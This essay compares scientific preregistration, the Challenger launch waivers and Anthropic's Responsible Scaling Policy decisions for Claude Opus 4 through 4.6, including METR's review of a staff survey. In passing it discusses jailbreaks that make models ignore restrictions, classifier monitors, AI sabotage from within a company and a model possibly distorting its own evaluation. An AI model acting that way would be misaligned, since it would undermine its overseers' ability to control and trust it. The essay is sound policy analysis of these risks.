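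O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, addressed differences between journals by matching each registered report with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period. The comparison covered every hypothesis in each paper, not only the first. On average, the results at least partly supported 46 per cent of the hypotheses in registered reports and 78 per cent in ordinary papers. This gap is smaller than Scheel and colleagues found, but still large. Matching by journal could not remove the effect of researchers choosing which ideas to submit. The people who classified the results also knew which kind of paper they were reading.

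O'Mahony expected reviewers' early scrutiny to at least produce clearer hypotheses, but the hypotheses were no easier to identify in registered reports than in ordinary papers. Reviewing a plan does not guarantee precise wording, and a safety framework could also remain vague after an outside body reviews it.

Preregistration seems to make less difference without a journal's promise to publish. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) describes two comparisons in psychology that pooled ordinary preregistered studies with registered reports. The first found positive results in 64 per cent of the pooled studies and 79 per cent of studies that were not preregistered. The second found 48 and 66 per cent. This fits the idea that a journal's control adds something to a public plan, but the studies differ too much in their samples and methods to settle the question.

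Registered reports also give researchers less reason to want a particular result, because once the journal has accepted the plan, it will publish the paper whatever the data show. A safety threshold cannot reduce the developer's motive in this way, because its purpose is to make the release depend on the result. The low rate of positive findings in registered reports therefore probably overstates what outside checking alone would do for AI. A closer counterpart to these researchers would be an independent evaluator whose contract guarantees the same fee and the right to publish, whatever the model scores.

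### Who compares the promise with the conduct

COMPare could find the discrepancies only because researchers had published their plans. Yet most of the articles went uncorrected, because COMPare had no power to correct them and the journal editors, who did, mostly declined. The editors had their own conflict of interest, since admitting an error in an article would have meant admitting that they had missed it.

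A journal could instead assign someone to compare the registration with the manuscript before publication. In *Discrepancy review* (2022), two journals used reviewers who had only this task. They checked 21 manuscripts, and the authors dealt with most of the reviewers' comments. This was a small feasibility study with no control group. Still, the authors had a good reason to respond, because the journal had not yet accepted their papers.

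A safety framework gives outsiders the same kind of public promise to check, but they often lack a full account of the developer's tests to compare it with. COMPare's team could read both the plan and the published article, whereas people outside an AI company may see only a summary of its tests, and the company decides what goes into it. The developer also acts as both author and editor, unless a law requiring it to follow its published framework gives a regulator some of the editor's power.

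The editors of *Annals* were right that checkers have to allow for good reasons to depart from a plan, though CONSORT already permits changes as long as researchers declare and explain them. Goldacre and colleagues counted every declared change as correct reporting, without judging the reasons. They added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and declared both. But in the trials they checked, researchers had declared only 14 per cent of their new outcomes as new, so a duty to declare needs enforcement as much as a ban would.

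A developer will sometimes have equally good reasons to change its criterion. It may discover that its chosen test marks correct answers as wrong, or that models now score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Forbidding any change would tie the release to a measurement known to be faulty. The developer could instead publish the old and new criteria, the result under each, and the date and reason for the change. Readers could then see whether the change had altered the decision.

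Timing matters more for a developer than for a researcher. A doctor who reads that a trial changed its main outcome can give the result less weight before prescribing the drug. But if a developer declares a changed criterion in the system card on launch day, the public already has the model. To offer comparable protection, the developer would have to declare the change before release, to someone who could still refuse it.

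## The Challenger launch and the waiver of safety limits

NASA, the US space agency, had people who could refuse a launch and a procedure for reporting problems to them. Before each Space Shuttle flight, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Managers then reviewed its readiness at the responsible NASA centre, the Shuttle programme office and headquarters. Contractors and managers completed all these steps before the Challenger flight of 28 January 1986. A joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

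The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, concluded that managers had apparently waived launch limits at the expense of safety. After studying the same records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a disastrous mistake, but not misconduct. Tighter control over waivers might have saved the crew if managers waived a sound rule because they wanted to launch, but if they followed procedure with a distorted idea of acceptable risk, they might have reinterpreted a stricter rule as well.

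### A joint without a backup

Morton Thiokol built each booster from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup in case hot gas got past the first. In a 1977 test, pressure inside the casing bent the joint open, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. The backup ring could then lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol did not expect serious trouble, and it was still arguing with Marshall about the size of the gap when Challenger flew.

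In 1980 NASA put the joint in category 1R, for parts that have a backup but whose complete failure could kill the crew. In the same entry, NASA admitted that it did not know whether the backup would seal once the motor passed 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. After further tests, Marshall moved the joint to category 1 in December 1982, formally recognising that the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle.

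Since 1977 NASA had required most flight systems to be able to suffer a failure and still end the mission safely. The booster joint did not meet this requirement, and NASA waived it in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Two officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, though the headquarters official who signed it denied any connection. Glynn Lunney, who managed the Shuttle programme and took part in the approval, testified that he had expected the second O-ring to work as a backup in most cases. People at Marshall and Thiokol kept counting on the second ring for years after NASA had officially stopped doing so.

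### Damage that became acceptable

Engineers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings, but it first did so on the second Shuttle flight. Later flights also showed damage in the rocket's nozzle joint, which had a similar double seal.

| Flight | Damage to the O-rings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First ring between two segments eroded by 0.053 inches | Not mentioned at the next flight's review |
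| February 1984 | Erosion in a segment joint and the nozzle joint | Accepted, because calculations put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Gas passed the first ring in two segment joints and heated one backup ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | First ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed; backup eroded by 0.032 inches | A formal launch constraint, which Marshall then waived |

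The supposed maximum erosion of 0.090 inches reassured managers because a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in the laboratory. That left a margin of about 5 per cent on a part that should not have eroded at all. The flight of April 1985 then produced erosion almost twice the supposed maximum.

Thiokol blamed the leak test. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty that shielded the rings could hide a faulty seal, so the technicians would now use 200. But the higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 and then to 200, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent. Witnesses from both organisations told the Commission they had known the test could make erosion more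 likely. They accepted this to be more confident that the first ring could seal.

Vaughan calls this pattern the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025) describes it as how departures from a norm become ingrained in an organisation. At NASA, reviewers compared each flight's damage with the damage on earlier flights instead of with the original design, which allowed none. Once they had accepted some erosion, slightly more looked like a small extension of normal experience. No manager had to decide afresh whether to fly people on a rocket whose seals burned. Eventually the booster project stopped classing erosion as an anomaly, so the system for reporting anomalies to the programme office did not cover it.

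Each safe return also seemed to show that the risk was low. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Before the Challenger disaster, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight had carried a 5 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been 0.95²⁴, or about 29 per cent. The safe flights could therefore rule out a very high risk, but not a risk that would probably kill a crew within a few years.

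### A constraint waived six times

In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint because a nozzle seal had failed. By Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in place until staff had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight, six in a row before the Challenger launch.

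Hot gas heated or eroded a nozzle seal on five of those six flights. The waivers were very hard to justify if "the problem" meant erosion, but if it meant a first ring that never sealed at all, Mulloy could argue that the new leak test had dealt with it. He also told the Commission that a constraint required him to present the latest data at each review and check that they fell within NASA's experience. On that understanding, new damage could make the next waiver easier by widening the range of experience he compared the next flight with.

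The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was between two segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion calculation had failed for one joint, it was suspect for the other. He answered that technicians already tested the segment joints at the higher pressure. Strictly enforcing the constraint might still have saved the crew, but only by grounding the Shuttle over a fault in a different joint.

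NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme office, which apparently never learned of this one. The Commission found no mention of it, or of the waivers, in any briefing for a flight review. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the file, although nobody had fixed the seals. Thiokol's Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." There is no record of a waiver for Challenger's launch. Marshall's tracking staff had marked the problem closed five days earlier, which Mulloy later called an error.

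### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. They had tested this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

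The evening before the launch, Morton Thiokol's engineers advised NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center by telephone not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. That flight, in January 1985, had leaked more hot gas past its seals than any other they had examined. Even the engineers who opposed the launch based their limit on a flight with badly damaged seals, because the shuttle had returned safely.

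Marshall's managers challenged the data. Someone pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had also leaked, at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest against launching, could not quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the advice, though he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch criterion on the eve of launch, and that with a limit of 53°F NASA might have to wait until April.

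Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objections. The Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

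The engineers could have made a stronger argument from records that both organisations already had. On the call, the participants compared only the flights with damaged seals, which had launched at 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious relationship between temperature and damage. The Commission also included the undamaged flights. Segment joints were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had no effect, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

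The higher leak-test pressure could account for some of this pattern, because all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it for the segment joints. But 6 of the 15 flights since that change had damage, and if temperature made no difference, the chance that those 6 would include all four cold flights is only about 1 in 90. Anyone on the call could have asked for this comparison, so better judgement might have stopped the launch without any new rule.

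### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

Boisjoly testified that engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that evening they had to show beyond doubt that it was not. Lund remembered it the same way: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He could not prove that the motor would fail, and he did not notice until days later that the burden of proof had shifted.

When evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose engineers can say only that the chance of disaster lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and everyone agrees to accept at most 1 in 100. The engineers can't prove either that the flight meets this limit or that it exceeds it. The flight therefore stays on the ground if they have to prove that it meets the limit, and goes ahead if they have to prove that it doesn't. AI developers also have to choose where to place the burden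 of proof when their tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

NASA's managers shifted the burden of proof again the next morning, over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, the main contractor for the orbiter that carried the crew, told them it could not assure a safe flight. The managers took this as a reservation because Rockwell had not plainly opposed the launch. The Commission agreed that Rockwell's advice was ambiguous and found that ice had not caused the accident, but it criticised NASA for apparently requiring a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

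The written launch criteria made this shift easier because people had come to treat them as a complete list of what mattered. The criteria contained no limit on joint temperature, so Mulloy maintained that the launch needed no waiver. Inspectors checking the pad for ice measured about 8°F on the right-hand booster, the one that later failed. They did not report it because no criterion covered surface temperatures.

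Mulloy's complaint about a last-minute criterion resembles the usual argument for fixing rules in advance. That argument is sound when someone wants to relax a limit shortly before a launch, but much weaker when someone has just noticed a danger that the rule's authors missed. A safety framework could allow for this by making it easy to add a restriction late and hard to remove one.

### Would a stricter rule have held?

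There is good evidence that people who wanted to launch had too much control over the limits. Mulloy, who was responsible for the boosters' readiness, both imposed the constraint and waived it. The Commission found no system that required all levels of management to consider such waivers. It also concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if that limit had been in the criteria. He testified after the accident, so hindsight may have influenced his answer, but an explicit limit would at least have made him consider whether it was too cold to launch.

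Telling more officials about the erosion did not always help, however. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters in detail on every earlier case. They recommended faster work on a fix but advised that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued. The Commission thought the briefing contained enough information to require corrective action before the next flight. The headquarters officials had neither imposed nor waived the constraint, but they also accepted the risk.

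Vaughan expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. She concluded from the records that NASA consistently followed a clear procedure for such decisions, and came to see the O-rings as an acceptable risk because its repeated repairs seemed to work. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she criticises the idea that organisations break rules because managers weigh the penalties against the gains. People who see nothing deviant in what they are doing don't weigh the penalties, so the threat of punishment does little to deter them. This shared view of risk differs from the individual bias that psychologists study, because new staff can inherit it even if they had no stake in how it arose.

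Boisjoly's testimony supports her. He was one of the strongest opponents of the launch, but he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions because tests suggested the backup ring would keep contact for the first fraction of a second after ignition. He had therefore accepted much of the risk that looks reckless in hindsight.

But NASA followed its procedures less consistently than Vaughan suggests. Marshall did not report the 1985 constraint as required, and it never entered the 1981 erosion in its problem-tracking system. Not everyone came to regard the damage as normal, either. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the repair team's slow progress with the word "HELP!" He came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals, but admitted that he had not told the right people.

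The best evidence that managers might have reinterpreted a stricter rule comes from an argument during Thiokol's private discussion. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was approved for 40 to 90°F, so he could not see how NASA could launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool even after several hours at 100 degrees below zero. If Mulloy had read the rule correctly, it relied on a measurement that could not detect the danger. A limit on the temperature of the O-rings would have been much harder to reinterpret.

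In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers wanted satellite images of the damage. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that managers refused the request and concluded, without adequate data, that the strike would only require repairs after landing. The investigators' findings were similar to those on Challenger, but they are not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she wrote a chapter of their report. Still, one manager's power to waive a constraint in 1985 cannot explain a similar failure 17 years after Challenger.

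An outside body with sole authority over waivers could have checked Mulloy's reasons, but it might also have gradually relaxed its standards if it had compared each flight only with the one before. To prevent that, it would have had to measure every request against the original requirement and consider all the earlier waivers. By January 1986, such a reviewer would have seen a joint designed to allow no erosion, a backup that NASA no longer counted on, and a request to fly for the seventh time under an unresolved constraint.

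## Anthropic's capability thresholds from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a new model was well below each capability threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Engineers faced the opposite burden of proof on the eve of the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that the flight was unsafe. In May 2025 Anthropic could not show that its Claude Opus 4 model was well below every threshold, so it released the model with safeguards that it was not sure were necessary. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the tests Anthropic used to rule out a model's ability to automate AI research. This time the company decided that the model was below the threshold, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

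### A weapons threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 all its models had the baseline protections of ASL-2, which include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending it against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires stronger defences against both misuse and theft. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the company's safeguards.

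A model needs ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic compares what such people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year. It admits that this comparison is hard to make in practice. But because the date is fixed, Anthropic measures every model from the same starting point instead of from the model before it, an advantage that NASA's flight reviews lacked.

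Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold. The model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for weapons work, including tasks on acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. This evidence did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was still investigating when it released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution. OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to cyber attacks.

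Anthropic did not apply this caution to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, because it judged that the model had improved too modestly to approach the threshold. It also kept the right to remove the protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model did not need them. However, it also released the later flagship models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under ASL-3.

Anthropic could be cautious because it had started early. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, which it judged to be safely below the threshold, it decided to have ASL-3 ready for its next most advanced model whether or not that model needed it. When the results on Opus 4 were ambiguous, management therefore did not have to choose between a long delay and a launch without protection. Karnofsky expected if-then commitments to have this benefit.

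### What the safeguards cost and whether the rule produced them

Most of the work on misuse concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks. The worst of these, according to Anthropic, extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many difficult steps over a long period, so an attacker would need repeated help. A single leaked fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin, matters much less.

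The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor what users write and what Claude answers, and block harmful exchanges as they happen. To build them, Anthropic's staff described forbidden uses, clearly acceptable uses and those in between, then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. Slower and more accurate monitors look for attacks that the classifiers missed, and outsiders can earn a reward for reporting a universal jailbreak. When a new jailbreak is found, staff can generate many variations on it and retrain the classifiers to recognise them. Anthropic expects this to take days or weeks.

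These safeguards cost money and annoy some customers. The classifiers add what Anthropic calls a moderate amount of computing to normal use. They also block some legitimate requests, so the company had to create a vetting process to exempt trusted organisations. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must authorise access to the model weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the weights. Anthropic expected meeting the security standard to require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

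Anthropic adopted these measures even though it was unsure whether it needed them, which is good evidence that the threshold affected its conduct. Karnofsky credits the policy with Anthropic's work on resistance to jailbreaks. He has a financial interest in the company, but the design of the safeguards supports his claim. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, which fall within the threshold, and Anthropic did not intend its ASL-3 measures to address harms outside the threshold. A company responding mainly to bad publicity would probably have begun with more common kinds of misuse.

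Anthropic might still have built something similar without a written rule. When it released Opus 4.6, its policy contained no threshold for cyber capabilities, but it was adding safeguards against cyber attacks, including faster detection of misuse, on judgement alone. The weapons threshold probably had more effect on timing, because staff knew that a model could reach it soon and that they could not properly release such a model until the protections worked.

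### A lighter security standard, days before release

On 14 May 2025, days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that the model was about to need. The revised standard required protection against fewer insiders, meaning employees who might steal the model's weights or help someone else steal them. Version 2.1 of the policy, dated 31 March, had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

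The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider is an employee without such access.

| Potential thief | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with no access to systems that process the weights | Not excluded | Covered |
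| Employee who has access or can request it | Not excluded, unless highly sophisticated and working for a state | Excluded |
| Any employee working for a foreign state | Excluded only if highly sophisticated | Excluded |

The amended standard therefore covered the employees who would find the weights hardest to steal and left out those who would find it easiest.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. The weapons threshold concerns many people getting an unguarded model, which the company thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so those employees did not change the risk much. For the threshold on automated research, it argued that the main danger was an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

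The argument about automated research is fairly convincing, but the one about weapons is weaker, because a small number of potential thieves does not show that the risk is small. One thief is enough to publish a model, and anybody with suitable computers can then run it without safeguards. Anthropic can block a jailbreak after discovering it, but cannot recall a stolen copy. Elsewhere in the same policy, the company tells its own testers to assume that the weights could be stolen. That does not make theft by an employee likely, and resources spent on preventing it would not have been available for work on jailbreaks.

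The timing of the insider amendment is harder to defend. An article posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on release day was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, and the amendment is easy to read as backpedalling. If a developer relaxes a requirement shortly before its first model has to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something about the risk or has found that it will miss the deadline. Anthropic said in its ASL-3 announcement that it would continue to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders, among other things. This is consistent with those defences being unfinished, but it does not prove that the company would have failed the older standard.

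The policy already had a procedure for missing a standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the manager in charge of applying the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave equal protection, and would have to share their plan with the board. If no such measures were adequate, Anthropic would have to delete the weights. With the amendment, Anthropic did not have to use this procedure for the excluded insiders. Still, it made the change openly. The policy required the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees some of Anthropic's decisions, and the published text records what changed and why. Critics could object within days because they had both versions.

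Within one month, Anthropic classified a model more strictly than its evidence required and reduced what that classification required of the company. If jailbreaks are the likelier route to catastrophe, the first decision improved safety more than the second reduced it. But a precautionary classification protects the public only as much as the safeguards that come with it, and the classification of Opus 4 alone doesn't show that Anthropic reduced the requirements.

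### Tests for automated research

AI R&D-4 is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic worries that such a model might speed up AI development until nobody could assess the risks in time, and that it might be an early sign that models could soon automate research in other fields, including dangerous ones.

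A model over this threshold needs ASL-3 security. Anthropic must also write an affirmative case, similar to a safety case. In it, the company must identify the main risks from a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it has reduced them to an acceptable level. A higher threshold, AI R&D-5, covers models that dramatically accelerate AI progress and requires at least enough security to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights.

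Anthropic had fixed the wording of the AI R&D-4 threshold but not the tests for it. In October 2024 it had stopped specifying its tests in advance and started requiring a general argument that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Both changes had sensible reasons, but they meant that if the existing tests stopped working, Anthropic would have to choose a replacement while deciding about a particular model.

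As usual with such tests, the tasks are easier than the real job, so a high score settles little. A person can write excellent short programs and still be unable to run a project for a month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives these results:

| Task | Level at which the test stops ruling the model out | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code for AI hardware | 100 times faster | 190 times with the standard tools, 427 with experimental ones |
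| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Helping a weaker model to do well in a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | About 21 and 22 in two versions |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests | 66% |
| Small research projects based on Anthropic's own work | 0.6 | 0.612 |

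Opus 4.6 exceeded the limit on five of the seven tests. Anthropic concluded that most of these tests were saturated and planned to drop the first six. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604 on the small research projects, just above the limit. Anthropic wrote in that model's system card that confidently ruling out the thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult.

The test results also conflicted. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.2 out of 45 hard software problems, just below the 22.5 needed to pass a much lower checkpoint. Yet it sped up the low-level code by more than Anthropic thought an expert could manage in 40 hours. The gap between the 190-fold and 427-fold speedups came from better tools around the same model. That is a serious problem for a threshold based on what a model can do, because somebody may build better tools a month after the release.

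Anthropic was also under what it called time pressure, and its staff used Opus 4.6 itself to fix faults in the testing software and analyse the results. The company thought there was little risk that the model had distorted its own evaluation, and said it had found no sign of dangerous goals. But it warned that teams working this quickly may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

### A biology test with a new passing mark

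It was also becoming hard to rule out that models had reached the next weapons threshold, which concerns models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme and would require ASL-4 safeguards. In one trial, experts with doctoral-level training used Claude to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures in each protocol. Fewer failures meant a more dangerous model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had registered that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered this figure to 1.8 because it believed this better represented the obstacles people meet when turning a protocol into laboratory work.

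The new limit made the warning harder to trigger. This did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, because the protocols written with its help averaged 6.6 critical failures, too many to trigger the warning under either limit. Readers can check this because Anthropic published both limits and the score. Most of the medical researchers in the COMPare study disclosed less when they changed their outcomes. The change would matter for a future model that averages 3, which would have triggered the warning under the old limit but will not under the new one.

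The same trial shows how much such a result can depend on test conditions. Protocols written with Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, so Opus 4.6 appeared less helpful, but its users had three days instead of four and might have done better with another day.

Anthropic avoided one of NASA's mistakes, which was to assume that each step was safe because it differed little from the last. On a set of questions about creative biology, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60, compared with 0.52 for Opus 4.5 and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic declined to treat these small increases as strong evidence that the latest model was about as safe as the last, because a series of gradual changes can cross an important threshold without anyone noticing.

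### A survey of sixteen staff

With its automated tests mostly saturated, Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff, mainly on whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the tools around it. For earlier models, the company had surveyed only its heaviest users of Claude. This time it included people from general research and maintenance, since heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged, however, that people who rarely use a model know less about what it can do.

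Eleven of the 16 said a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted these five directly. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the system card, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported in its summary that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into a replacement.

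It was reasonable to question inconsistent answers, but Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers pointed to danger, so it could correct a mistaken "yes" but not a mistaken "no". Suppose that 4 of the 16 would say yes after careful thought, and that each person has a one in four chance of misunderstanding the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, 6 people say yes at first, 3 of those 4 and 3 of the other 12. If the company then clears up every misunderstanding among those 6, 3 remain, although the correct figure is 4. One-sided checking lowers the count in this example, but not to zero. For the count to reach zero, the five must have been mistaken or have felt some pressure to change their minds.

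The staff's other comments support the official conclusion. They reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, lost track of large bodies of code and lacked taste in finding simple solutions. They estimated that it made them 30 to 700 per cent more productive, with a median of 100 per cent. Doubling a researcher's output is remarkable, but it does not show that the model could replace the researcher. But several respondents thought the model had enough raw ability for an entry-level job and was held back by its tools and its limited knowledge of the context. With some human guidance, it had sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day.

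Anthropic had not decided beforehand what survey result would rule the threshold out. It wrote that for a model over the threshold it would broadly expect many positive answers from staff across most or all kinds of work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision, were therefore free to interpret five initial positive answers either way. The psychological experiments on hiring suggest that people are most likely to adjust a criterion to suit the result when it has been left open like this, although the evidence that early commitment prevents it is weak.

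In the system card, Anthropic described the argument for ruling out the threshold as more tenuous than for any earlier model, said that the margin of safety was unclear, and expected that models in the near future could well cross it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed that ASL-3 was the right level for the model but objected to going ahead on the basis of an employee survey. He thought that the system for making such decisions had broken down, though he considered every other company's system worse.

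### What METR accepted and what it faulted

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, examined this reasoning after Anthropic repeated it in its February 2026 Risk Report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

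METR's most basic criticism was of the answers staff could choose from, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had believed there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could soon replace a researcher, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any figure.

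METR also thought that the survey's wording could push staff towards reassuring answers. Staff could see from the title that the survey was about ASL-4, and from the introduction that it was one of the main inputs to that decision. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these problems and the small sample minor. It was more concerned about whether staff can judge such things at all. Its own randomised trials on software developers had made it sceptical that people accurately estimate AI's effect on their work, especially when they have spent little time with the model.

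The review also found an error in the count. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five people it had contacted never directly answered the question again. The company had counted this person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different". METR considered this a significant problem. It wrote that an accurate summary would say that 15 participants put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR raised the issue in its original review, published in May (METR, 2026), but left it out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report. It saw no reason to think that staff were strongly pressured in the follow-up conversations, but it had seen only summaries of them.

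One missing answer could not have changed the decision, but it shows how small choices add up. Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, filled in one it did not have, and dropped the survey question's word "modest" when describing the assumed improvements in tools. Each choice made the published result look slightly more reassuring than the original answers, and each was easy to justify or overlook. We would expect this pattern from motivated reasoning, but with so few choices, carelessness could also produce it.

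Beyond the survey, METR's remaining objection was that a model that cannot fully automate AI research could still do all the programming and run all the experiments while people decide what to study. Progress might then accelerate dramatically, with many of the same dangers, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the harm the threshold is meant to prevent. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research can serve as an early warning for research in other fields, although it thought this was probably true.

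METR agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. It would likely have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original Risk Report. But Anthropic couldn't examine months of public use when it was deciding whether to release the model. METR's agreement therefore shows that the decision probably turned out well, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence at the time.

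The review was thorough but late and not fully independent. METR formally began it on 6 March, a month after the release. Anthropic shared private material and answered questions, which revealed the uncounted answer. Anthropic could also veto publication, because the two organisations were still piloting the process, but it did not do so and removed nothing from the text. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove only sensitive details.

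### A report instead of a verdict

Anthropic had anticipated this difficulty. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report meeting the AI R&D-4 standard for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 repeats the reason, which was to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities" to comply with its policy.

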